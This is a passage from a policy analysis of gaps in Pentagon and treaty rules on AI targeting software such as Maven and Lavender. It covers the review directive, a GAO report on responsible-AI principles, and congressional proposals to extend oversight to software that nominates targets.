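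| Find | Does not cover the drone or the software | Take care to spare civilians |
| Fix and track | Does not cover them | Do everything feasible to verify the target |
| Target | Does not cover the software; whoever authorises the missile must use appropriate care | Refuse attacks with excessive civilian harm; choose means that reduce it |
| Engage | Covers the missile's design and testing; no senior review, because an officer selected the truck | Call off the attack if the truck proves to be civilian |
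| Assess | Provides for monitoring the missile's performance, not the nominations | Investigate suspected war crimes |

The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, but doesn't specify how much thought this requires. An officer who clicks "accept" when software proposes a truck as a target has probably selected it, even without watching the video. The Pentagon would therefore require two rounds of senior approval for a drone that hunts tanks in an empty desert, but none for a semi-autonomous missile aimed at a city target that software chose and an officer approved in 20 seconds. A developer could avoid the review by moving target selection from the drone to a computer at headquarters and adding an approval button.

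A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would have the same gap. For example, the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover Lavender, because it assigned scores to people but did not fire weapons.

An officer using software that recommends targets still has to comply with the law of war. A 2021 Pentagon memo also sets out six principles for using AI responsibly, including oversight and monitoring, but it isn't binding. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published the answers of officials responsible for ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets or support decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials described project requirements that weren't aligned with the principles, and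 three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to judge the Pentagon as a whole, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is harder to excuse. The office that helps teach the principles was authorised to fill ten posts in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026.

CSIS would close the gap by treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would similarly have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". The Senate's version, NOTUS reports, would forbid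 using AI to plan attacks unless the process incorporated "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't explain what those levels are either.

The Pentagon has a reasonable objection to such a broad rule. Maven also tracks friendly forces and fuel, and officers plan missions with maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts. If every program that influenced a strike counted as a weapon, senior officials would spend their time reviewing routine software. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates targets, ranks them or proposes weapons. Even then, officials would have to decide which updates needed a new review. Replacing the language model in Maven would probably be a substantial change, but adding new intelligence each day couldn't count as one.

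Extending the directive to such software would help, because developers would have to test it under realistic conditions, make its data sources auditable, and show operators clearly what it does and what it leaves to them. The last requirement might have corrected the staff's belief at Minab that Maven would flag stale intelligence. But the directive sets no minimum review time and requires no test of how many wrong nominations reviewers catch, so software could meet all its requirements even if the officer using it approved every nomination.
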